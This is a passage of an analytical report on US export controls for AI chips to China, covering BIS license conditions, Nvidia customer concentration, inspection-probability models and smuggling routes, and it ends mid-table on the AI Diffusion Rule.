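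The buyer needs its own KYC procedures to keep prohibited users off the chips. The exporter obtains a description of these procedures and sends it to BIS with an account of the site's physical security. The exporter can verify the terms for rented chips through the buyer "if necessary," which weakens the check because much of the evidence about a Chinese cloud company may come from the company itself. BIS writes that it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, but it reserves the choice of method.

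Independent testing is the most objective condition. Before export, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm the chips' performance in the United States. It can test a sample from each batch. This should stop an exporter from passing off a more powerful chip as an H200, but it provides no information about the buyer.

In the supply certification, which also has little to do with checking customers, the exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). For example, if those customers had received 1 million H200s, at most 500,000 could go to China and Macau.

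The exporter is responsible for submitting all this, and Nvidia resisted at first. In early February 2026, the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the KYC condition as drafted, according to The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. That description is fair, and the main weakness of the conditions is that they work through an intermediary.

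### How the licenses have worked so far

BIS has approved far more chips than have arrived. The Decoder reported in *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* that by May 2026 BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each and had approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors, but no chips had shipped. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Larger deliveries came later in the summer, after China began granting its own import licenses.

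Nvidia shipped licensed chips to China only briefly. It sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced that shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips.

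On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of BIS licensing records. According to the records, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. BIS granted the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all the approved chips were shipped, the 50% cap would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models.

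With so few deliveries, there is little evidence yet on whether Chinese buyers keep to the conditions. There is more evidence on how well BIS examined the applicants, and it is not reassuring. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that BIS cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. The company had an empty office and ties to the blacklisted firm Wise Road. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes two approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. A year earlier, BIS had told sellers to look for much the same signs. The House committee adds that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, but this doesn't show that BIS approved them or that they were in fact fronts.

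Haste may be part of the explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people familiar with the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Commerce Department has defended its approach by pointing to the additional national security requirements in the January 2026 rule, and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

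Large Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent are clearly real companies that can power a data center, so the concern with them is possible military ties. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with Baidu and the carmaker BYD. BIS approved 272,000 chips for these four, or 31% of the total, according to figures reported by AsiaOne. Being on the list does not automatically make a company a military end user under the EAR, so the approvals may well have been lawful. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the share raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review.

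## How concentrated the demand for AI chips is

Hyperscalers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, down from 69% a year earlier. Of the $107.6 billion total, $60.1 billion came from customers Nvidia classes as "Hyperscale" and $47.5 billion from "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise," according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Checking the hyperscalers, which takes a seller an afternoon each, therefore still covers most of these sales by value, but a much smaller share than in 2025.

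### Nvidia's two groups of customers

Nvidia defines hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Its other category covers data centers built specifically for AI, across industries and countries. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, describes this second category as neoclouds and frontier labs (the developers of the most advanced models), though its name suggests that it also includes ordinary companies. Neither definition mentions nationality, so a large Chinese internet company could count as hyperscale. The hyperscale category may therefore be wider than the American cloud operators that BIS exempts from the license requirement for countries such as Malaysia.

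Nvidia has published the split for every quarter since early 2024. Some of those quarters, with the latest one added, look like this:

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($ billion) | Other data center ($ billion) | Hyperscale share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 48% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 59% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
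| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The hyperscale share has fallen to 56% over the past year, but it started from an unusually high level in October 2025. In the six quarters before that, it ranged from 48% to 59%, so the current share is close to normal. Hyperscalers spent 71% more than a year earlier, and their share fell only because other customers spent 195% more.

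The categories in the table are also not fixed. During the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one company, which it does not name, from the other category to hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and adjusted the earlier quarters to match. This raised hyperscale revenue for the January 2026 quarter from $33.8 billion to $42.2 billion. If the reclassification explains the whole difference, that one company bought $8.4 billion of Nvidia's products in three months, or 13% of data center revenue. The old figures also show hyperscale's share of data center revenue falling from 59% in October 2025 to 50% in April 2026.

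So at least until this year, the customers outside the hyperscale category included one buyer on the scale of a hyperscaler.

### The growth of the neoclouds

Nvidia's quarterly revenue from the non-hyperscale category stayed between $15 billion and $17 billion from October 2024 to October 2025, then tripled within a year. Nvidia does not say how much of the increase came from neoclouds, but they probably account for a large part of it.

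Some neoclouds now get the newest chips as early as the hyperscalers do. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reproduces the company's press release, lists the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius among the first operators of the Vera Rubin racks, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A company like CoreWeave, whose shares trade on a US stock exchange, is not much harder to check than a hyperscaler. But in its accounts, Nvidia puts CoreWeave in the same category as the one-year-old company near Kuala Lumpur, which is much harder to check.

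That invented order was worth $600 million. At that size, $47.5 billion would pay for 79 orders in a single quarter, which gives an idea of the work involved. The true number could be lower, because the largest neoclouds and labs spend billions at a time, or far higher, because an ordinary company may want only a few racks.

Nvidia knows some of these customers unusually well because it helps support them. Tunguz, a venture capitalist citing the company's financial commentary, says Nvidia has $102 billion in commitments for cloud services and data center leases, including $32 billion in agreements directly with neoclouds. These commitments give Nvidia good reason to examine a neocloud's finances, power supply and tenants, but also a reason to keep selling to it. In November, Kress promised to be "disciplined & selective" with this support, and Tunguz expects smaller operators without much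 capital to grow more slowly as a result. If so, the hyperscale share could rise again.

### The company on the invoice

All these figures sort revenue by the kind of customer that ends up with the chips, which is often not the company that pays Nvidia. In its quarterly filing (10-Q) for the three months to July 26, Nvidia (2026) distinguishes between direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, and indirect customers, which buy its products through direct customers. Direct customers are often server makers, while indirect customers include neoclouds, ordinary companies and public bodies. Cloud providers and AI model makers can be either, so the same hyperscaler may buy some orders directly and others indirectly.

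Nvidia's direct sales also look concentrated, but the figures are hard to interpret. In the first half of its fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of total revenue. In the second quarter, which ended in July, only one customer reached 10%, the level at which US companies must disclose a customer's share of revenue. That customer accounted for 16%, so at least two of the three must have fallen below 10% that quarter.

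The revenue by customer headquarters, which can be worked out for each quarter from the same filing, suggests what happened:

| Headquarters of the direct customer | April 2026 quarter ($ billion) | July 2026 quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Everywhere else | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Sales to Taiwanese companies more than doubled in three months, while sales to American companies fell slightly. Yet revenue from hyperscale customers, most of them presumably American, rose by 13% in the same period. The most likely explanation is that some large American buyers began ordering more of their racks through Taiwanese server makers. The racks may well have gone to the same data centers as before.

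A count of direct customers can make demand look more or less concentrated than it is. It looks more concentrated when one server maker fills orders for a hundred different companies, and less concentrated when a hyperscaler divides its orders among three server makers.

### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate counts chips regardless of how the owners obtained them, and includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei as well as those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would provide the same performance.

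These in-house chips help explain why ownership is more concentrated than Nvidia's sales. Google holds about a quarter of all AI computing power, more than any other company, and relies heavily on its own tensor processing units (TPUs), according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data. TPUs that Google installs in its own data centers don't count as Nvidia sales, and no outside seller has to vet Google as a buyer. This in-house use may become less typical. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Any company that sells TPUs to outside customers faces the same questions about them as Nvidia does about its own.

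The ownership figures are estimates, and those for Nvidia chips depend on several assumptions. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, then adjusts the shares slightly based on how much each company says it is investing. For example, it raised Meta's share for the past year. The total for the five companies is probably more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

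Data on smaller owners is thinner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset covering the largest American hyperscalers and cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers, so a neocloud in Malaysia would not appear in it by name.

The 71% may also be out of date, because it describes the end of 2025, when the hyperscale share of Nvidia's sales was near its peak. Nvidia sold $272 billion of data center products in the nine months to October 2026, up from $194 billion in the whole previous fiscal year, but the hyperscale share of those sales fell from 64% to 56%. Hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power has probably fallen too, unless they have been adding their own chips very quickly.

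### The share of the top four

Economists often measure concentration with the four-firm concentration ratio, or CR4, which is the combined share of the four largest companies:

CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

Here s₁ is the largest company's share, s₂ is the second largest's, and so on. Nobody publishes all four shares for AI chips, but the available figures set limits on the result.

| Who is counted | What is known | CR4 |
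|---|---|---:|
| Nvidia's direct customers, first half of fiscal 2027 | Three had 16%, 15% and 13% of total revenue, and no other reached 10% | 44–54% |
| Nvidia's largest data center customers, 2024 to early 2026 | Four or five made up about 50% of data center revenue | About 40–50% |
| Owners of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Five had 71%, including about 25% for Google | About 60–71% |

The top three direct customers accounted for 44% combined, and the fourth for less than 10%, so the top four together accounted for less than 54%.

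The four largest data center customers have a combined share (CR4) of about 50% if the "about 50%" figure covers four companies. If it covers five, the CR4 is at least about 40%, because the largest four must account for at least four-fifths of the five companies' combined share.

The same reasoning works for owners. Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers have 46% between them, so the smallest of those four can have at most 11.5%. Leaving that company out gives a CR4 of at least 59.5%. The upper limit assumes that no company outside the five belongs in the top four.

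By any of these measures the market is concentrated, and by ownership it is very concentrated. But CR4 ignores everyone outside the top four. If four buyers have 60% of a market, the other 40% could belong to four buyers with 10% each or to 400 buyers with 0.1% each. The CR4 is 60% either way, but a seller has eight customers to check in the first case and 404 in the second. The figures for AI chips show the largest buyers' share fairly well, but not the number of small buyers, which may matter more than the CR4 for export controls.

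### Where the chips are

Different kinds of concentration help at different stages of enforcement. Having few buyers makes it easier for sellers to decide whether to ship, having few sites makes it easier for officials to check that the chips arrived, and having few users makes it easier for cloud companies to screen their tenants. A market can be concentrated in one of these ways but not the others.

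A hyperscaler counts as one buyer even though it may run dozens of data centers in many countries, while a neocloud may have only one. If every hyperscaler doubled its number of sites, the four largest buyers' share of demand (the CR4) would stay the same, but officials would have many more sites to visit.

Nvidia's press release mentions a planned buildout in Australia of up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. That could mean two very large campuses, or 77 sites the size of the 26-megawatt Malaysian example. The same release introduces a design for complete AI data centers in modular containers, which partners build and test before delivery. If the design sells well, small sites will be quicker to set up and probably more common.

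Nvidia's accounts do not show what share of AI chips is located outside the United States. The closest substitute is the share of revenue from customers headquartered abroad, which rose from 22% in the April quarter to 38% in the July quarter. Nvidia warns that this figure does not measure location. It leaves out an American hyperscaler's data center in Malaysia and includes a Taiwanese server maker's rack in Virginia. It is also hardly plausible that enough chips moved abroad in three months to explain the increase.

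The figures for individual places also call for caution. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only 1.3% of revenue in the July quarter, yet Nebius, a Dutch company, is one of the first operators of Nvidia's newest racks. European neoclouds therefore presumably buy much of their equipment through server makers elsewhere. The $7.9 billion from China and Hong Kong may include parts for servers that Chinese manufacturers sell abroad, as well as ordinary graphics cards.

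Nvidia estimates that in fiscal 2026, 24% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers based outside the United States and Europe. If that proportion still held in the July quarter, and nearly all the Taiwanese revenue came from data center products, roughly $6.5 billion of equipment went through Taiwan to these end customers. This is only 7% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, but it equals almost eleven of the $600 million Malaysian orders. Many of these end customers may be legitimate companies in Japan or the Gulf.

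### Who uses the chips

The owner of a chip is often not its user. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Google divides its computing power among its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, its other internal uses and its cloud customers. Meta owns many chips and also rents computing power from others. A hyperscaler can therefore use chips that Nvidia sold to a neocloud, and a start-up can use chips that Google owns.

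It is hard to say whether the use of AI chips is more or less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading AI developers, including OpenAI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the top frontier labs. This computing power presumably goes to the hyperscalers' own products, such as advertising and recommendations, and to an unknown number of cloud tenants. If the frontier labs are also the largest individual users, the combined share of the four largest users (CR4) is below 50%, lower than for owners.

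The use of AI chips may become more concentrated, though. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the world's total, and thinks the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years. More neoclouds could then own the chips while a smaller number of large developers rent them.

Who counts as a chip's user is debatable. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their cloud customers use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer earns money from this, but it may not control the chips or be able to switch them to its own research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses each developer's accounting to decide whether the chips count as the developer's. Anthropic pays for the computing power and books all the revenue, so the chips count as Anthropic's. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing power and booked only 20%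 of the revenue, so the chips did not count as OpenAI's, even if they were doing much the same work as those counted as Anthropic's.

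## Why a few large buyers are easier to police, and where the argument fails

A few large buyers should be easier to police than many small ones for at least six reasons. No single author sets out all six, so the list below combines arguments from researchers who see computing power as a practical place to control AI with the reasoning that seems to lie behind BIS's exemption for American companies.

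| Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Each buyer costs a fixed amount to check, so fewer buyers allow deeper checks | Large buyers have more chips and sites to check |
| Large American companies have assets, licenses and reputations to lose | They may be too important to punish, and they can press the regulator |
| They keep audited records and meter use | Their tenants may include restricted companies |
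| Their sites are large and easy to see | Nobody can see from outside whether the chips are still there |
| Officials can compare chips sold with chips installed | A small error in a large inventory can hide thousands of chips |
| Inspectors can concentrate on the remaining buyers | Smugglers go there too, and there may be hundreds of small buyers |

The most advanced AI models need an enormous amount of computing power. Most developers find it impractical to build their own data centers, so they rent from cloud companies, most of which are American. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, therefore call computing power "a node for oversight" and propose KYC duties for the companies that rent it out. Heim, then at the research organization RAND, described AI computing power as "quite concentrated with the big hyperscalers"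 while discussing the AI Diffusion Rule on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025.

### The cost of each check

Some checks on a buyer take as long for a small order as for a large one. Tracing the Malaysian cloud company's owners through three company registers would take just as long if it had ordered 20 servers instead of 2,000. Licensing can also involve the same work whatever the size of the shipment. Heim gave the example of Microsoft, which needed a separate license for every shipment to a data center in the United Arab Emirates. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single approval could have covered many countries, which would have helped an agency short of money.

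A small model gives an idea of how much this could matter. Its figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of what BIS can do:

- BIS has 1,000 inspector-days a year, roughly the work of five people, and divides them equally among the buyers.
- One buyer is diverting chips, and the inspectors don't know which.
- Each day of work at that buyer has a 5% chance of uncovering the diversion, whatever happened on the other days.

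The chance of catching the diverter within a year is then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^(D/N)

Suppose inspectors divide 1,000 working days equally among all buyers and have a 5% chance of detecting a violation on each day they spend on a buyer. With ten buyers, each gets 100 days, and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99%. With 500 buyers, each gets two days, and the chance is 1 − 0.95^2, or 10%. If the daily chance is only 1%, the results are 63% and 2%.

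This comparison is too favorable to concentration because it ignores the size of the buyers. If ten companies own as many chips as the 500 did, each is 50 times as large, and the same missing truckload of servers is harder to find. Suppose a day's work at one of the large companies is 50 times less likely to uncover it, which makes q 0.1%. The chance of detection then falls to 10%, which eliminates the advantage of having fewer buyers.

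| Assumption | 10 buyers | 500 buyers |
|---|---:|---:|
| A day's work is equally effective at every buyer | 99% | 10% |
| A day's work is less effective at a larger buyer, in proportion to its size | 10% | 10% |
| The same, but each buyer first needs a day of paperwork | 9% | 5% |

In the last row, inspectors spend a day on each buyer's ownership and finances before they look at any servers. That takes half their time with 500 buyers and 1% of it with ten, so the concentrated market has the advantage again, with about twice as much time left for inspecting servers.

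The 99% figure would still be roughly right for a large company that diverted chips in proportion to its size, since a diversion 50 times as large is easier to find. Having fewer buyers therefore helps a lot against large-scale diversion and saves work on questions that officials need to ask only once per company, but it helps much less with finding a few hundred missing servers.

### Assets, penalties and political influence

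A penalty deters only a company that can pay it. The maximum civil penalty for illegally reselling $600 million of servers is $1.2 billion. If the Malaysian company resold its whole order and moved the proceeds abroad, BIS might recover little more than the company's $2 million in capital, and the founder could start again under another name. A hyperscaler could pay the full amount. It also has less reason to resell chips, because it usually wants more of them than it can get. The American think tank IFP cites Oracle's Larry Ellison, who described himself and Elon Musk "begging for GPUs" at a 2024 dinner with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

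Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who appeared on the same podcast as Heim, pointed out that large cloud companies have lawyers, big compliance teams and the security certification that US agencies require of their cloud suppliers. They can follow complicated rules, and they could lose government business if they don't.

Fines alone may not deter large buyers, though. According to IFP, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, an average of $80 billion each. A $1.2 billion penalty is 1.5% of that average. Losing the right to export would hurt a company far more, but it would also disrupt the banks, hospitals and public agencies that depend on its cloud services. BIS would probably hesitate to impose that penalty, and the company would know this.

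Large companies may also influence the rules. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the AI Diffusion Rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google," arguing that it would have given these companies a large advantage over foreign cloud providers and over neoclouds from most of the world.

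That shows that the three companies stood to benefit, but not that they steered the regulator. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, found it interesting that they did not support the rule, even though it could have eliminated many of their competitors. Goodrich was less surprised, arguing that industries rarely welcome oversight of most of their business and that companies once raised similar objections to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, then complied with it. According to Goodrich, companies also objected that the rule would restrict them while Chinese suppliers took their markets.

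The seller may have more political influence than any of its buyers. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, 2026), describes Huang as often at President Trump's side in Washington. Such access does not guarantee protection. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after press reports of extramarital affairs, one of which raised national security concerns. According to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026), the resignation lasted 11 days, and Huang now faces questions in Congress on several matters, including export controls.

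It is also unclear how much BIS decides for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) If that is accurate, the important arguments took place above BIS, where the largest companies presumably have the best access. But the resulting rule was stricter, which suggests that this access has limits.

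Large buyers also have bargaining power over the seller. Nvidia's largest direct customer spent about $15 billion in the July quarter, and a compliance officer would need very good evidence to hold up its orders. Nvidia can refuse small buyers more easily. IFP wrote in 2025 that several firms were willing to buy every chip Nvidia could produce, which suggests that turning away a doubtful start-up should cost Nvidia little. IFP nevertheless argues that chip companies profit indirectly from smuggling. In a shortage, that profit would come mainly from higher prices, because smugglers add to demand for the same chips.

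### Metered use and restricted tenants

Cloud companies already meter use for billing, and Egan and Heim note that a customer's billed chip-hours are easy to convert into a total number of calculations. A cloud company can also cut off a customer, whereas the US government cannot recall a chip that has reached China. Heim argued on ChinaTalk that because chips are easy to smuggle, governments should instead control computing power through a continuing relationship with whoever operates the data center.

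A trustworthy owner may rent chips to an untrustworthy customer. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the same podcast that ByteDance was a top customer of both Oracle and Google. This was not diversion, since no rule at the time generally prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. But it means that a company can use chips it could not legally have bought, even when those chips are in the right building, owned by the right company and constantly metered. Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities.

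Patel and colleagues reply that this was deliberate, because the US wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American clouds, which could cut them off relatively easily if necessary. That strategy is reasonable against a company that needs computing power every day, for example to run a chatbot. It is weaker against one that rents chips to train a model, because that company can copy the finished model's weights and leave. Heim similarly pointed out that someone who steals a model's weights no longer needs the chips that produced them.

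Under the November 2026 rule, a hyperscaler's size can even make it more likely to exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, which corresponds to about 750 chips of the H200's power. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centers together if they are linked, sharing resources and balancing work among themselves over a network. A hyperscaler with 20 linked sites would exceed the threshold by renting 38 chips of that power to Chinese companies at each site.

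Having few cloud companies makes it easier to catch a tenant that splits its work among several providers to avoid attention, because five companies can share information about their customers more easily than 500 can. But large competitors that share this information may violate antitrust law, and Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what they may share.

### Buildings that anyone can see

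Tens of thousands of AI chips are hard to hide because they need a large power connection and a lot of cooling. Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that in places like Loudoun County, Virginia, you can see the difference between an AI data center and an ordinary one from a car. A map of AI data centers would at least give officials a place to start.

A data center's building reveals little about what happens inside it. Goodrich recounted reports that Nvidia had inspected some data centers once to confirm that its chips were there, and that the operators then packed everything up and shipped it out. If the reports are accurate, the operators had built whole data centers to deceive the inspectors. Goodrich also described a site in Malaysia where a Chinese company operated a data center across the street from a large Nvidia cluster, with the same landlord. Anyone could see both buildings, but not whether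 the Chinese company was using the chips in the cluster.

A hyperscaler would find it much harder to empty a site unnoticed than a company that bought servers only to resell them. Removing 2,000 servers would cut the site's electricity use by at least 20 megawatts, which the utility would see. Paying customers would also lose their service, whereas the reseller has no customers using the servers.

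Smaller sites are also easy to overlook, including some that could exceed the new threshold for Chinese tenants. According to Dylan Patel, Malaysia alone was adding about 3,000 megawatts of data center capacity within a few years.

### Comparing sales with installations

In principle, officials could find missing chips by subtraction:

missing chips = chips delivered − chips installed − chips in storage or repair − chips retired or lawfully resold

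The seller knows the first number and the buyer knows the others. With ten buyers, there are ten sets of records, all kept by companies that already count their equipment for their accountants. Outsiders currently cannot do the calculation even roughly. When ChinaTalk's guests discussed what share of the chips sold to countries like Malaysia ended up in China, Goodrich said no one really knew, because only the suppliers and server makers could see the numbers.

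Large orders can suggest a violation even without an inventory. In 2025 IFP examined orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip that companies in China could still buy. US rules prohibited using these chips in supercomputers above a certain performance. IFP calculated that the three companies could stay within the limit only by spreading the chips over almost 500 data centers, with fewer than about 2,700 chips in each. Since AI data centers benefit from being large, IFP thought this unlikely and called the size of the orders a red flag. Shortly afterward, according to IFP, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports violated the supercomputer restrictions.

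This calculation worked because the orders came from three well-known companies. If 500 unrelated companies had ordered 2,600 chips each, the total would have been the same, but no single order would have been suspiciously large.

Subtraction works less well for detecting small losses from a large stock. Suppose a hyperscaler owns 1 million AI chips and its records are 99.5% accurate. The other 0.5% is 5,000 chips, nearly seven times the number that would reach the new threshold for Chinese tenants. A dishonest employee could sell a few hundred of them without noticeably changing the total. Checking individual serial numbers would help, since honest mistakes should be scattered across many sites, while a theft would probably show up at one or two.

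The comparison also depends on knowing who received the chips, which Nvidia may not know if a server maker or distributor handled the sale.

### Smugglers choose the least-checked buyer

Goodrich compared checking every data center, without knowing where the data centers and chips are, to looking for a needle in a haystack. If hyperscalers could account for all their chips, inspectors could ignore more than half of the haystack. But the violations inspectors are looking for probably involve chips that hyperscalers don't hold.

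To see how much this matters in the inspection model, suppose ten large buyers take 56% of the chips, which is hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center sales, and 490 small buyers take the rest. This time the diverter is one of the small buyers. BIS still has 1,000 inspector-days, and each day spent at the diverting company again has a 5% chance of detecting the diversion.

| How inspectors spend their time | Days per small buyer checked | Chance of catching the diverter |
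|---|---:|---:|
| In proportion to sales | 0.9 | 5% |
| Only on the small buyers | 2.0 | 10% |
| Only on the 50 most suspicious small buyers | 20 | 51% |

The last row assumes that the diverter is among the 50 suspicious companies four times out of five.

If inspectors divide their time in proportion to sales, each large buyer gets 56 days, and a diverter there would face a 94% chance of detection. The sales-weighted average for the whole market is 55%, but a smuggler would choose a smaller company, where the chance is 5%. Spending all the inspectors' time on the smaller companies would only double that chance, because there are 490 of them.

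The small buyers' share of the market is also too large to ignore. One percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter is $1.08 billion, which would buy about 3,600 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, or nearly 29,000 chips. Goodrich said in January 2025 that the fastest American supercomputer for modeling nuclear weapons had 44,000 GPUs. Smugglers who obtained 1% of Nvidia's output for two quarters would have more chips than that, even if hyperscalers and other legitimate buyers received the other 99%.

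A smuggler also doesn't need to buy them all in one place. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in most countries could have bought up to 1,699 H100s a year, or the equivalent in other chips, without a license. Patel and colleagues warned that many smugglers might already be dealing in such small quantities and could carry on. Seventeen companies, each buying the maximum, could have obtained almost all of the 29,000 chips in a year. BIS never enforced the rule, but any exemption for small orders has the same weakness.

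Patel and colleagues also point to Huawei, which has used a complex network of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools. According to IFP, Huawei bought more than two million advanced chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) from TSMC through such companies. TSMC is one of very few companies that can make such chips, so having few sellers evidently does not help much when a buyer succeeds in hiding its identity.

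Defenders of concentration can reasonably reply that a smuggler who has to use 17 companies instead of one must pay more people, any of whom might talk, and sign more false certificates. Patel and colleagues concede that even small orders would have left more of a paper trail under the AI Diffusion Rule, because buyers would have had to notify BIS. Egan and Heim add that a small number of chips in China is not a strategic concern in itself, though they recognize that someone could gradually combine many small purchases into something more powerful. Displacement therefore makes smuggling slower and more expensive, even if it doesn't stop it.

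The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also make it harder for smugglers to use small buyers. Its new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts American companies but covers most of the doubtful ones there. Smugglers may respond by moving to a sixth country. BIS has said that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on them. Smugglers may also found American companies, since the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not its size. ALX Solutions, the company in the California smuggling case, would have met the headquarters condition.

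In the model, not visiting hyperscalers raises the chance of detection only from 5% to 10%, while good information about which small buyers to visit raises it from 10% to 51%. Chip sellers, server makers and distributors have much of that information, since they are the first to see unknown addresses and unexplained money, but they have no general duty to pass it on to BIS.

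## Rules that give known companies an easier route to chips

BIS can't easily tell which small buyers it should visit, but it can give buyers a reason to identify themselves. A company that discloses its owners and customers to BIS and opens its buildings to inspection gets chips sooner and with less paperwork, while others must apply for licenses or accept smaller quantities. BIS has tried several versions of this arrangement since 2024. They differ mainly in what a company must do to qualify, and the newest requires only an American headquarters.

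### Validated end users

BIS has run a validated end user program since 2007. It originally let approved sites in China and India receive certain American goods without a separate license for each shipment. On September 30, 2024, BIS opened the program to data centers outside the D:5 countries. Most of the world needed no license for AI chips at the time, so the change mattered mainly in places such as the Gulf states, where BIS had required a license since October 2023.

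A data center that applies must tell BIS far more than an ordinary chip seller could find out:

- who owns it and how the company is organized
- who its customers are and who it expects them to be
- which chips it wants and how much computing power it plans to run
- how it protects the building and the network
- who supplies its equipment, and how it manages the risks from those suppliers

The operator must also accept visits by US officials. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides on the application. The US government may also ask the host government for assurances.

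Once BIS approves a site, suppliers can ship the approved items there without waiting for individual licenses. The operator reports to BIS twice a year on the chips it has received and the customers it serves. If it breaks the terms, BIS can withdraw the approval. This threat can work even where a fine might not, against a company that has no assets in the United States but wants more chips.

Applicants supply most of the evidence, so the program still depends on officials to check it. Applying also carries a fixed cost, which a large operator can spread over many more chips than a small one.

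### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS split the data center program in two and made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added one for the weights of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceptions and approvals eased the requirement for parties that BIS trusted. The trade alert *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to companies and destinations willing to accept security measures.

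Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a license. For the D:5 countries and Macau, BIS would presume denial. Everyone else, including buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, fell in between, with these options:

| Route to chips in the middle countries | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies headquartered in the US or the 18 allies | A share of the company's own computing power |
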